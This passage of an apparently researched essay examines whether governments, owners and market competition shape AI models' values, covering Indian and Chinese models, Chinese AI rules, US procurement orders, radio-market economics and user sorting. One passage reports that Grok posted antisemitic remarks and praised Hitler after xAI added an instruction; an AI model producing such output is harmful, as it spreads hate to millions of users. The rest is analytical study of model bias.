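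The simplest explanation is that adapted models inherit their values from a foreign base, but this can't be the only cause. Sarvam-M fits the explanation, since both it and its base, Mistral 3.1, lean towards American opinion. However, Krutrim-2, which may have no foreign base, was also more similar to American opinion (0.46) than to Indian opinion (0.35). Chae and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic text. A country that does its own pretraining doesn't depend on another company's choices about data, but the text available to it may already contain many translations and Western subjects.

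Imported post-training data is at least as plausible a cause. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra used machine translation to turn English instructions and answers into Hindi or other Indian languages. They added little original Hindi writing, and one source of it contained only about 6,000 how-to articles. If an American answer advises the woman in Lucknow to put her own needs first, the Hindi translation will too. Training on that translation makes the model more fluent in Hindi, but also teaches it the original writer's judgment. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that models quickly pick up the balance of opinion in their fine-tuning examples.

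Agarwal and colleagues mainly blame the imbalance in the data, because a little translated Hindi can't offset a huge amount of Western text. The mixture arithmetic supports this explanation if the local text is general and spread thinly through training. The explanation is less convincing for text about the disputed questions, since a few thousand Chinese news articles were enough to shift Llama 2's answers about China. A country may therefore need less text than this explanation suggests, provided that people there wrote it and it contains their judgments.

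South Korea plans a separate project to rival the leading Chinese open models, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, including 800 billion won for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Technical data such as Korean engineering manuals would help the model compete but wouldn't teach it Korean views on social questions such as divorce.

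None of these studies properly separates the explanations. Doing so would require comparing models built from the same base, with one fine-tuned on translated answers, one fine-tuned on answers by local writers, and one trained on more local text before fine-tuning. The translated answers seem the cheapest to change.

Developers may also fail to instil local values because they rarely train for them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that makers of regional models judge them mostly on language tasks. A developer who wanted to train for local values would often lack data on what those values are. *LKValues* (2026), which tries to align models with the values of Sri Lankans, notes that surveys designed for this purpose remain scarce, especially in poorer countries and for languages with little text.

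Yao and colleagues came closest to a deliberate attempt to give models the values of particular countries. They fine-tuned 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B, each for one country and on one source of data, but these still fell well short of the human samples. The training sets were small, with between 222 and 2,060 examples. The versions trained on survey data were also limited because the researchers reduced each country's spread of answers to the most common one.

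## Models made under different governments and owners

Most makers of national models adapted a foreign base model and seldom trained it for local values, so their weak results don't show what a country could do if it tried harder. Comparing Chinese and American models is a better test, because companies in both countries pretrain leading models themselves, and Chinese rules specify which values developers' services must uphold. If control over a model determines its values, Chinese and American models should answer contested questions differently.

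### What the Chinese rules cover

In July 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and harmful falsehoods. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

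The Communist Party officially lists twelve core socialist values, including harmony, freedom, equality, patriotism and the rule of law. These values are too broad to settle whether a doctor may help a patient die. The bans are more specific, but they mostly protect the state and public order, and none of them concerns divorce or what grown children owe their parents.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets tests for compliance with the rules. It lists 31 kinds of risky content, eight of them under core socialist values and nine under discrimination. Each provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 kinds, and at least 90 per cent of the answers it samples must contain none of this content. It must also reject any source of training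 data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The provider needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. The questions it must answer have to cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", which means the model has to discuss Chinese history acceptably. That may be why Naseh and colleagues found mostly stock statements and few refusals among DeepSeek-R1's censored answers. R1 came out before the standard took effect, but the drafters, who included DeepSeek, worked from a February 2024 technical document.

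Chinese regulators apply the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 72 services that completed registration in March and April 2026. By July, regulators had acted against more than 14,000 products in a campaign against abuses of AI, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. The Georgetown University group that translated the standard is less sure that regulators apply its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

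### Twenty models and two questionnaires

Haslett and colleagues tested whether models share the values of the country where they were made. They chose ten models from American companies, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They gave each model the MFQ-2 moral questionnaire and the 19 World Values Survey questions about which actions are justifiable.

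The researchers put every item to each model in English and in Chinese. They told the model that it was American or Chinese, or gave it no nationality. They averaged 20 answers to each item. After centring and rescaling the answers, they computed the cosine similarity between each model's answers and each human respondent's. For the World Values Survey, the human answers came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

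All 20 models answered more like Americans. To see how much a model's origin mattered, the researchers fitted a regression with two factors, the respondent's nationality and the model's country. For the World Values Survey, the result amounts to

similarity to Chinese people − similarity to Americans = −0.30 + 0.03 × origin

where origin is ½ for a Chinese model and −½ for an American one. The gap is therefore about −0.285 for Chinese models and −0.315 for American ones. Being made in China removed about a tenth of the lean towards Americans.

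That estimate leaves out five models that refused all 20 times they were asked at least one of the questions, such as the one on abortion. Three were American (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5), so refusals on these subjects aren't limited to one country's models.

On the MFQ-2, a model's origin made no detectable difference. The average Chinese answers to this questionnaire were slightly closer to Americans, as noted earlier, but all 20 models leaned towards Americans much more. The World Values Survey is still the better evidence, because the average Chinese answers to it were closer to Chinese people, as one would expect.

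Prompts affected the models' answers more than country of origin did. On the World Values Survey, the similarity between a model's answers and a respondent's was 0.042 higher when the language of the questions matched the respondent's nationality, and 0.038 higher when the model was assigned that nationality. A matching country of origin added only 0.008. Switching from English to Chinese brings a model closer to Chinese people and takes it further from Americans, so on average it narrows the gap by twice 0.042. Switching the assigned nationality as well would narrow it by about 0.16 in total. That is about half the overall gap, though Haslett and colleagues call the effect slight. A user can evidently change a model's answers more by changing the prompt than a change of developer would.

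The models' disagreements with Chinese respondents concern private life. Chinese people rated homosexuality and casual sex as less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without entitlement as more justifiable. The models' answers were closer to the Americans' on all four. Homosexuality was the only one of these questions on which a model's origin clearly mattered. The Chinese models, if anything, rated it as slightly more justifiable than the American ones did.

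On the MFQ-2, statements about care accounted for about a third of the models' lean toward American answers. Americans and models endorsed these statements strongly, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Developers in both countries train assistants to be harmless, and Haslett and colleagues point out that harmlessness is close to what the care statements measure. Shared training text and distillation from American models are other possible causes.

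Haslett and colleagues centred the answers, so their scores would not show a difference in overall strictness between Chinese and American models. A model's advice may also not match its questionnaire answers.

### Statements that people argue about

Other researchers have found that Chinese and American models do hold different values. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) gave two American and two Chinese models 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates, and asked them to set out the arguments on each side and then agree or disagree.

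The researchers scored the answers on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One is power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. For example, agreeing that the United States should abolish its Electoral College lowers a model's power distance score by one point, and disagreeing raises it by one. The four models being tested helped assign these scores. In a sample, human checkers confirmed 94.65 per cent of the links between statements and dimensions.

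Negru and colleagues report that the two groups of models differ in the same direction as Chinese and American people do on all six dimensions. However, this comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers. Agreeing and disagreeing with a statement get opposite scores, so the groups come out as near mirror images however rarely their answers differ. The comparison can therefore show the direction of a difference but not its size. The match in direction is some evidence, since all six dimensions would match by chance only one time in 64 if they were independent. But one statement can count towards several dimensions, which makes the evidence weaker.

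The scores for all the relevant statements give a better idea of how large the differences are. For these scores, each model answered in its home language on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
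| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On every dimension, the two American models, which come from different companies, differ more from each other than the American average does from the Chinese average. Negru and colleagues judge that Qwen fits Chinese values throughout, while DeepSeek departs from them on power, achievement and indulgence. They suggest that the two may reflect different sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had an international audience in mind.

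Some individual disagreements matter more than the averages. The American models agreed that everyone should have the right and means to decide when and how to die, and the Chinese models disagreed. The American models also favoured banning unpaid internships, while the Chinese models did not. Both questions are contested and fall outside the subjects that Chinese censors usually watch. The researchers used Google Translate for the Chinese versions and no Chinese speaker checked them, so some of the disagreements may come from wording. With only two models per country, the study also can't separate national differences from the habits of particular companies.

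Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report a clearer national split in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*. In their audit, Western models consistently prioritised values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favoured relational values such as harmony. They trace this to both pretraining and human feedback, and call for models aligned to local cultures. Haslett and colleagues describe an older comparison with a similar result, in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values and two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist ones.

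Huang and colleagues found American and Chinese models nearly unanimous on realistic dilemmas. The split between autonomy and harmony would be more convincing if it also appeared there. A model can rank harmony above autonomy and still tell a woman who is considering leaving her job that she should do what is best for herself.

### Writing about China and the United States

The differences are easier to find on political subjects. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3) wrote letters, reports, plots for novels and other texts about 60 political issues. Half the issues were about China and came from American news, and the other half were about the United States and came from Chinese news.

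The researchers combined each issue with 100 everyday writing requests, three framings and two languages to make 36,000 prompts per model. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as favourable, neutral, critical or a refusal, after doing well on 500 texts that people had labelled. The following percentages are the researchers' results averaged over the two models from each country. Almost all the remaining texts were neutral.

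| Subject | Language | American models: favourable / critical | Chinese models: favourable / critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | English | 12 / 37 | 14 / 31 |
| China | Chinese | 27 / 25 | 39 / 13 |
| United States | English | 22 / 14 | 13 / 19 |
| United States | Chinese | 26 / 12 | 15 / 30 |

In English, the Chinese models criticised China about twice as often as they favoured it, and only a little less often than the American models did. In Chinese, they favoured it three times as often as they criticised it. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek will therefore see less change, on average, when using English than when using Chinese. The choice of topics may explain some of the criticism, because some, such as cyber-espionage and foreign influence campaigns, came from American news.

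Refusals explain little of these results. Even when asked in Chinese about Chinese issues, DeepSeek refused only 3.7 per cent of requests and Qwen 5.3 per cent. The models from the two countries wrote the requested texts but took different positions in them.

Lim and Röttger measured how much models' answers differed by language and by country of origin. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and is the square of the distance that Agarwal and colleagues used for Indian opinion. Averaged over the issues, the divergence was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin. If the scores use base-2 logarithms, 0.056 is roughly the divergence between a group of models that takes a given position half the time and one that takes it 77 per cent of the time.

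Models from the two countries differed most on subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet and censorship of entertainment. Language had an especially strong effect on texts about Xi Jinping's governance and China's response to Covid-19. On issues concerning the United States, a model's origin often had more influence than language. Chinese models, for example, were more critical of American conduct in Latin America.

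This evidence does well on the first of the four tests of a real difference because the researchers varied the requests widely. It also covers disputed subjects and uses a task people actually give assistants. But the study has no human comparison, so we can't tell how the gap compares with the one between Chinese and American writers. Also, a model that writes a favourable letter on request might not endorse it when asked for a judgment.

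### Politics and everyday morality

Chinese and American models may differ sharply on subjects that the Chinese state controls and much less on everyday morality, which would reconcile most of these results. China's rules cover separatism and the national image in detail but barely address family life. On subjects the rules don't cover, developers in both countries draw on much the same web text, training methods and teacher models. This would explain why Chinese models can describe Taiwan as an inseparable part of China but answer questions about divorce like Americans.

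But regulation can't be the only cause of the political differences. GPT-4o-mini's American developer doesn't have to follow Chinese rules when training it, yet the model also writes more favourably about China in Chinese. State media in the training data probably contributes, as the Llama experiment suggested. Models from the two countries also differed over American economic policy and the American response to natural disasters, which the Chinese rules don't mention. American models also write more favourably about the United States, which no law explains.

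The moral part of the account is true on average but not for every question. The models disagreed about the right to die, and a comparison based on 19 or 36 items can hide a few such cases, as well as differences between companies in the same country, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. One developer may leave a moral question alone because no official has asked about it, and another may happen to train its model differently.

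These studies also don't measure both kinds of difference on one scale. Haslett and colleagues report similarities between questionnaire answers, while Lim and Röttger report divergences between the positions taken in texts, so we can't tell from their figures how much larger the political gap is. A fairer test would give the same models requests about Taiwan, care for elderly parents and assisted dying, in both languages, and label all the answers the same way. It would also need people from both countries to answer.

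Until someone runs that test, the most likely conclusion is that a government can produce large, consistent differences when it sets out what a model may say and tests for it. A general instruction to uphold national values seems to affect moral judgments much less. If the Chinese government wanted models to share its citizens' average views on casual sex or corporal punishment, developers would probably have to train for those views directly, as Bhatia and colleagues did with abortion.

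### An owner who steers

Private owners can steer models as well. Elon Musk has often said that he wants Grok, the model made by his company xAI, to be less "woke" than its rivals. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. The company apologised and removed the instruction.

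The episode shows how fast one owner can change a model's output to millions of people, but offensive posts are a poor guide to the values the model expresses more generally. In the broader comparisons described earlier, Grok looks much less unusual. By Parikh's account, it ranked people and countries much as other models did on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, and it shared their Canadian lean in McIntyre's report. These similarities are surprising given Musk's politics.

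Neither comparison tracks Grok across versions, so they can't show how far xAI has moved it or in which direction. They may also miss some of xAI's steering, because the company can give the Grok that replies on X different written instructions from the version that researchers reach through a developer interface.

Owners have the means to change a model's values. Rozado moved GPT-3.5 to the political right with a small set of political texts, and xAI can alter every stage of Grok's training. If Grok's underlying values do resemble its rivals', perhaps xAI has relied on instructions and focused on a few prominent topics, leaving the rest of the model's judgments to the usual data and methods. Something similar seems to have happened in China, where developers control the answers that the authorities check and leave many others alone.

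### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government has tried to influence models through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order discourages regulation of models in the private market but tells federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

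*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies instructions for applying the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the federal agencies. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their buying procedures. A vendor must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The instructions expire after two years unless the office renews them.

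Agencies have been putting this into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter on the principles in May, and the Pentagon issued guidance in October, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft's "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The agency issued a final version on October 1 that incorporated some public comments, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It took effect on October 19, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

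Neutrality is fairly easy to check when two requests differ only in the side they favour. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of bias because ChatGPT wrote poems praising Joe Biden but refused to write any praising Donald Trump. Vought suggests that vendors test for this kind of bias by comparing answers to paired political prompts.

Neutrality is harder to define when people disagree about the facts or about which facts matter. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a model explains a pay gap partly by unconscious bias, its developer might regard that as a summary of research, while a federal buyer might regard it as dogma. LeCun raised the same problem about unbiased assistants.

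The American rules still leave developers much more freedom than the Chinese ones. They cover federal purchases, not what the public may use. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Vendors can also meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, such as by publishing its written instructions. In principle, a company could sell an openly conservative or openly progressive model if it made such a disclosure.

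In practice, federal contracting probably makes models more similar. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid anything an official might call partisan, and it may prefer to maintain one model for all its customers. Agencies may also ask about training done abroad and about changes made to comply with any non-federal government's rules, which would include those of American states. None of these documents measures whether any model's answers have changed.

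### More difference between models, less range within them

When governments and owners impose positions, models can become more different while each one offers its users less. Let M be the model a person uses and A the position it takes on some disputed question. The total variety of positions, measured as entropy in bits, has two parts:

H(A) = I(A; M) + H(A | M)

The first, I(A; M), is how much we learn about the position from knowing the model. The second, H(A | M), is the variety that remains within each model.

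Suppose two equally popular models each argue for one side of a territorial dispute in half of their answers and for the other side in the rest. The total diversity of answers is 1 bit, all of it within the models. If two governments then each require one model to take their own side, the total stays at 1 bit, but all of it is now between the models. In a study comparing the two, the measured difference would rise from zero to its maximum, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two equally weighted models equals I(A; M), the between-model part of the total. But a person who uses only one of the models would now see one position instead of both.

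Government rules can also reduce the total range of views that models express. If a government bans a position from every model in its market, people there lose access to it through those models, however many companies compete to serve them. The registration of many new Chinese services therefore doesn't imply a wider range of views on Taiwan. A neutrality rule could also narrow the range, though less severely, if every vendor settled on the same cautious summary of a dispute.

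Supporters of dispersal might reply that any model with firm values is narrow. A Catholic hospital may want an assistant that always opposes assisted dying, and that assistant would add to the diversity of values among models even though its own answers never varied. But the hospital's patients can consult another model, while someone whose government controls every lawful service may not be able to.

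A position that a government imposes on models may not represent the country's people. People within a country disagree a lot, as Yao and colleagues found in four Asian countries. If a government makes every model give the same answer, the models reflect its view instead of that disagreement. LeCun compared AI assistants to a free and diverse press, but if every country had only one official newspaper, the press would vary between countries and still not be free, because each government would control what its paper printed.

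## What competition and user demand do to the range of models

A developer that no government steers still has to attract users, and that alone may lead it to offer the same values as its rivals. Economists have studied this problem in broadcasting. In 1952, Peter Steiner showed how competing radio stations could all offer the same kind of programme, while one company that owned every station would offer several.

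### Steiner's model

*Economic Perspectives on Media Mergers and Consolidation* (Dukes, 2005) explains the model with an audience that splits 80–20 between pop and classical music. The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose 800 people want an assistant with default A, 200 want default B, and nobody will use an assistant with the other default. Each developer offers one model, earns the same from every user, and splits users evenly with any rival that offers the same default.

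If 800 of 1,000 users want default A and 200 want default B, three rival developers will all choose A, because a third of the 800 is about 267 users and B would bring only 200. No developer then offers the default that the other 200 want. A single company that owned all three models would gain nothing by dividing the 800 among them, so it would offer both defaults and reach all 1,000 users.

With four rivals, A is worth 200 users to each, so the fourth is indifferent between A and B. With five, A is worth only 160, and the fifth developer offers B. In general, if a people want A and b want B, some developer will offer B once the number of developers n is large enough that

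a/n < b, or n > a/b

If users split 600–400, two developers are enough. If only 20 people in 1,000 want B, they have to wait for the fiftieth developer.

Entry also has to be cheap. If a model needs 250 users to cover its costs, no fourth developer will enter, and nobody will offer B. Open-weight models help most here, because a group that fine-tunes an existing model may be able to serve 20 people without losing money.

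### How AI may differ from radio

Listeners in Steiner's model paid nothing, so a station earned the same from each listener, however much they liked its programs. Dukes points out that the result changes when customers pay. With three rivals, B becomes the better choice if its users will pay over a third more than A's users. A Catholic hospital might well pay that much more for an assistant that shares its view of assisted dying. An owner who cares more about politics than profit might offer B at a loss.

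Variety is less likely when users will accept a model that isn't their first choice. Wildman and Owen, in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, note that the single owner's advantage disappears if everyone would accept one second-best programme rather than have none. If the 200 people who prefer B will settle for A, a single owner has no reason to build B. Competition also takes longer to produce B, because rivals offering A now share all 1,000 users, and a developer gains by offering B only once five others offer A. AI assistants probably fit this case better than radio does, because someone who dislikes a model's opinions about divorce can still use it to fix a spreadsheet.

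Unlike a radio station, an assistant can also give different users different answers. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) analyse a market of self-interested providers. If providers can tailor their models to each user, then under a condition they call weak market alignment, every user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned common model. If each provider must treat all users alike, the models may give users no useful information even when that condition holds. The theorem is about how well the market serves users, and they could do well even if every model had the same default.

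### Radio after 1996

In 1996 the United States relaxed its limits on how many local radio stations one company could own, and allowed more mergers in larger markets. *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2001) used that difference to estimate how mergers affected variety in 243 markets. Between 1993 and 1997 the average number of owners in a market fell from 18.6 to 14.9, while the number of formats, such as country or classical, rose from 11.5 to 14.8.

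The number of formats increased everywhere, and most where mergers were most common. Markets with more than 30 stations lost about nine owners each and gained 4.2 formats, while markets with fewer than 15 stations kept nearly all their owners and gained 2.7. By the main estimate, a market gained one extra format for roughly every seven owners it lost.

That estimate is fairly fragile. Several of Berry and Waldfogel's alternative calculations show no clear effect on the total number of formats, and one shows the opposite effect. Sweeting (2010) found in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* that companies that bought competing music stations made them more different from each other but also more like other companies' stations, so total variety didn't rise. Format labels can also exaggerate variety. Of the 30 songs that rock stations played most, 14 were also in the top 30 on "alternative"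 stations.

The radio evidence therefore gives only modest support to the idea that fewer owners produce more variety, but it is stronger evidence against assuming that having more owners necessarily increases variety.

### Whether people choose a model for its values

Steiner's model assumes that people choose by content. The best evidence on whether they do so with AI comes from an experiment with 1,884 Americans, reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026). Participants compared answers from four AI systems and later chose one to help them answer questions, for which they were paid based on accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and less likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 in the paid one.

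Overall, 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. The paper's figures imply a rate of about 65 per cent when neutral labels hid the models' names and 77 per cent when the brand names were shown, so brands explain only part of this loyalty.

Other studies also find that users of different chatbots differ in their politics. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers built a left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning one. The left-leaning one attracted 88.8 per cent of liberals and 75.4 per cent of moderates, and the right-leaning one attracted 64.2 per cent of conservatives. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1.67 million fact-checking requests on X in 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity.

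However, people may be choosing a model for its company's reputation rather than its values. Andrew Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans he surveyed with two colleagues judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models available by late summer 2025. If that is right, many Republicans were choosing a model that leaned away from their own politics. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Yet Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that mainstream chatbots other than Grok still leaned left and had barely changed.

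Brookings also tested two assistants aimed at American conservatives, the closest the market comes to a developer offering B. Gab's Arya offers different values, giving conservative answers to almost everything, but it is a worse product. Its answers varied between attempts on 42.5 per cent of the questions, and it often garbled the wording of its choices. Truth Social's Truth Search, which relies on Perplexity, is closer to cosmetic variation. It cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets and still scored left of centre on both political quizzes.

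Many users don't seem to consider values when choosing a model. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes users and businesses that choose Chinese models for their price and performance and disregard the censorship. Quartz also reports that companies treat a model's country of origin as secondary. Chinese developers therefore have little reason to offer foreign customers models with different values.

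### Pressures towards the same default

Business customers strengthen the pull towards A. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that people are more likely to ask a company's chatbot "Where is my order?" than to ask it about Taiwan. A shop gains nothing from an assistant with unusual views on Taiwan, and could lose customers if the assistant expressed them.

Ordinary users may also reward neutrality. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans make 180,126 judgments of political answers from 24 models, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*,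 adds that more users trusted the neutral answers. A developer who wants the largest audience therefore has a reason to aim for the same neutral style as other developers.

Developers have begun to measure that style. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political bias in its own models and competitors such as GPT-5, Gemini and Grok, and released the data so that rivals could check it (Harvey, 2025, *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*). OpenAI has its own test, and Brookings wants the industry to adopt a shared one. Training towards a shared test would probably make models handle political questions more alike, though an answer that sets out both sides fairly may serve a user better than a choice between two partisan ones.

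General leaderboards probably do less to push models' values together directly. Some rank models by having people vote for the better of two answers. Suppose two equally able models differ only in having default A or B, and voters prefer A by 80–20, like Steiner's users. If every vote depended on values, B's model would rank about 240 Elo points lower. If only one vote in 20 did, A's model would win 51.5 per cent of the votes and the gap would be about 10 points. Leaderboards may matter more because of what they don't measure. A developer can move up the rankings by spending its budget on coding scores, but not by spending it on learning what Sri Lankans think about divorce. Direct evidence of either effect is scarce.

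### When each model learns from its own users

Demand can also push models apart. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that a newspaper's slant follows its readers' preferences and that ownership explains little of the variation. This finding complicates LeCun's comparison with a diverse press. If the same holds for AI, the diversity of models will depend more on how much their users' preferences differ than on how many owners there are.

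Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback from users could have this effect. They trained two copies of each of three open models by preference optimization on feedback from simulated users, 90 per cent of whom were Democrats for one copy and Republicans for the other. The simulated users' preferences came from Pew surveys. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ.

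| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all five runs with each model, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. Qwen's copies also diverged on whole subjects that the researchers had left out of training. But gentler training produced differences on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions for Qwen and Mistral. The test also used multiple-choice opinion questions and did not cover advice.

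The researchers then simulated a market in which 5,000 users repeatedly choose among four models according to political fit. Each model's position z, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), changes after each round by

η(f − z) − λz

where f is the average feedback from the model's own users, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls the model back to neutral. The position stops changing when z = ηf/(η + λ). With the paper's main settings (η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01), a model ends up five sixths of the way from neutral to its users' average. With λ at 0.05, it goes only half way. Small initial differences grew in the main simulation, because each model attracted users who pushed it further in the direction it already leaned.

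Real audiences are much less divided than 90–10. With two equally popular models, the largest partisan gap in the human experiment would split each model's audience about 60–40, putting the audience's average a quarter as far from neutral as a 90–10 split would. Within the range of settings the experiments support, the simulated models sometimes, but not always, drifted apart.

Models trained on feedback from different users can diverge, and competing companies don't normally share their users' feedback. This is one of the better arguments that separate ownership matters. In a test on a small Qwen model, two copies differed on 31.9 per cent of questions when they learned from separate feedback and on 3.8 per cent when both learned from the whole population. Törnberg and colleagues regard such divergence as a danger to shared political knowledge and suggest pooling feedback to prevent it.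 Someone who wants value diversity could read the same result as a reason to keep feedback separate.

### Counting models by how much people use them

A thousand models with different values add little to what people encounter if nearly everyone uses three others. Economists allow for this by calculating an effective number from each product's share of use, s:

effective number = 1 / Σs²

Σs², the sum of the squared shares of use, is the chance that two randomly chosen uses involve the same model. The effective number of models is 1/Σs². If ten models have equal shares, the effective number is 10. If three have shares of 60, 20 and 10 per cent and seven others split the last 10 per cent, it is about 2.4.

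The same formula can also measure the effective number of value sets if models with the same values count as one. If the top three models in that example share the same values and the other seven all differ, one value set has a 90 per cent share and seven split the rest, so the effective number is only about 1.2.

Actual usage is close to this example. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives estimated visits to the websites of the seven largest chatbots in October. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* gives shares of monthly users in May.

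| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Others | Effective number of assistants | Effective number of value sets if the top three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 7.0% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 15.6% | about 3.2 | 1.4 |

Use of AI services has become less concentrated. In February 2025 ChatGPT had 75.7 per cent of web traffic to them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*, which implies an effective number of services of roughly 1.7. But much of the change has little to do with values. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes Gemini's growth to Google's control of Search, Android and its office software.

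Developers use open-weight models more than these figures suggest. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models, Chinese open models averaged about 13 per cent of weekly use over a year and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks, according to Quartz. Programming and technology made up 39 per cent of that use. For use by the general public, The Decoder put DeepSeek's share of web traffic at 3.2 per cent in February 2026. Comparable figures for national models such as Typhoon or Sarvam-M are hard to find, but if ten of them each took 0.1 per cent of web visits, the effective number of assistants would rise only from 2.52 to 2.57.

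Whether the top three agree depends on the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models from five countries took the same abstract political position, and concluded that "market diversity does not produce political diversity". But in Gundlach's test, Anthropic's models differed from the others on how much control people should keep over AI. If ChatGPT and Gemini agree on that question and Claude differs, the effective number of value sets, calculated from October's web visits, is about 1.5.

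Users' preferences also limit the effective number of value sets. When Steiner's fifth developer offers B, everyone has the default they want, but 80 per cent of people still use A, so the effective number is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5. It would be the same if one company owned both defaults. A low number can therefore mean that a minority has no model it likes, or only that the minority is small.

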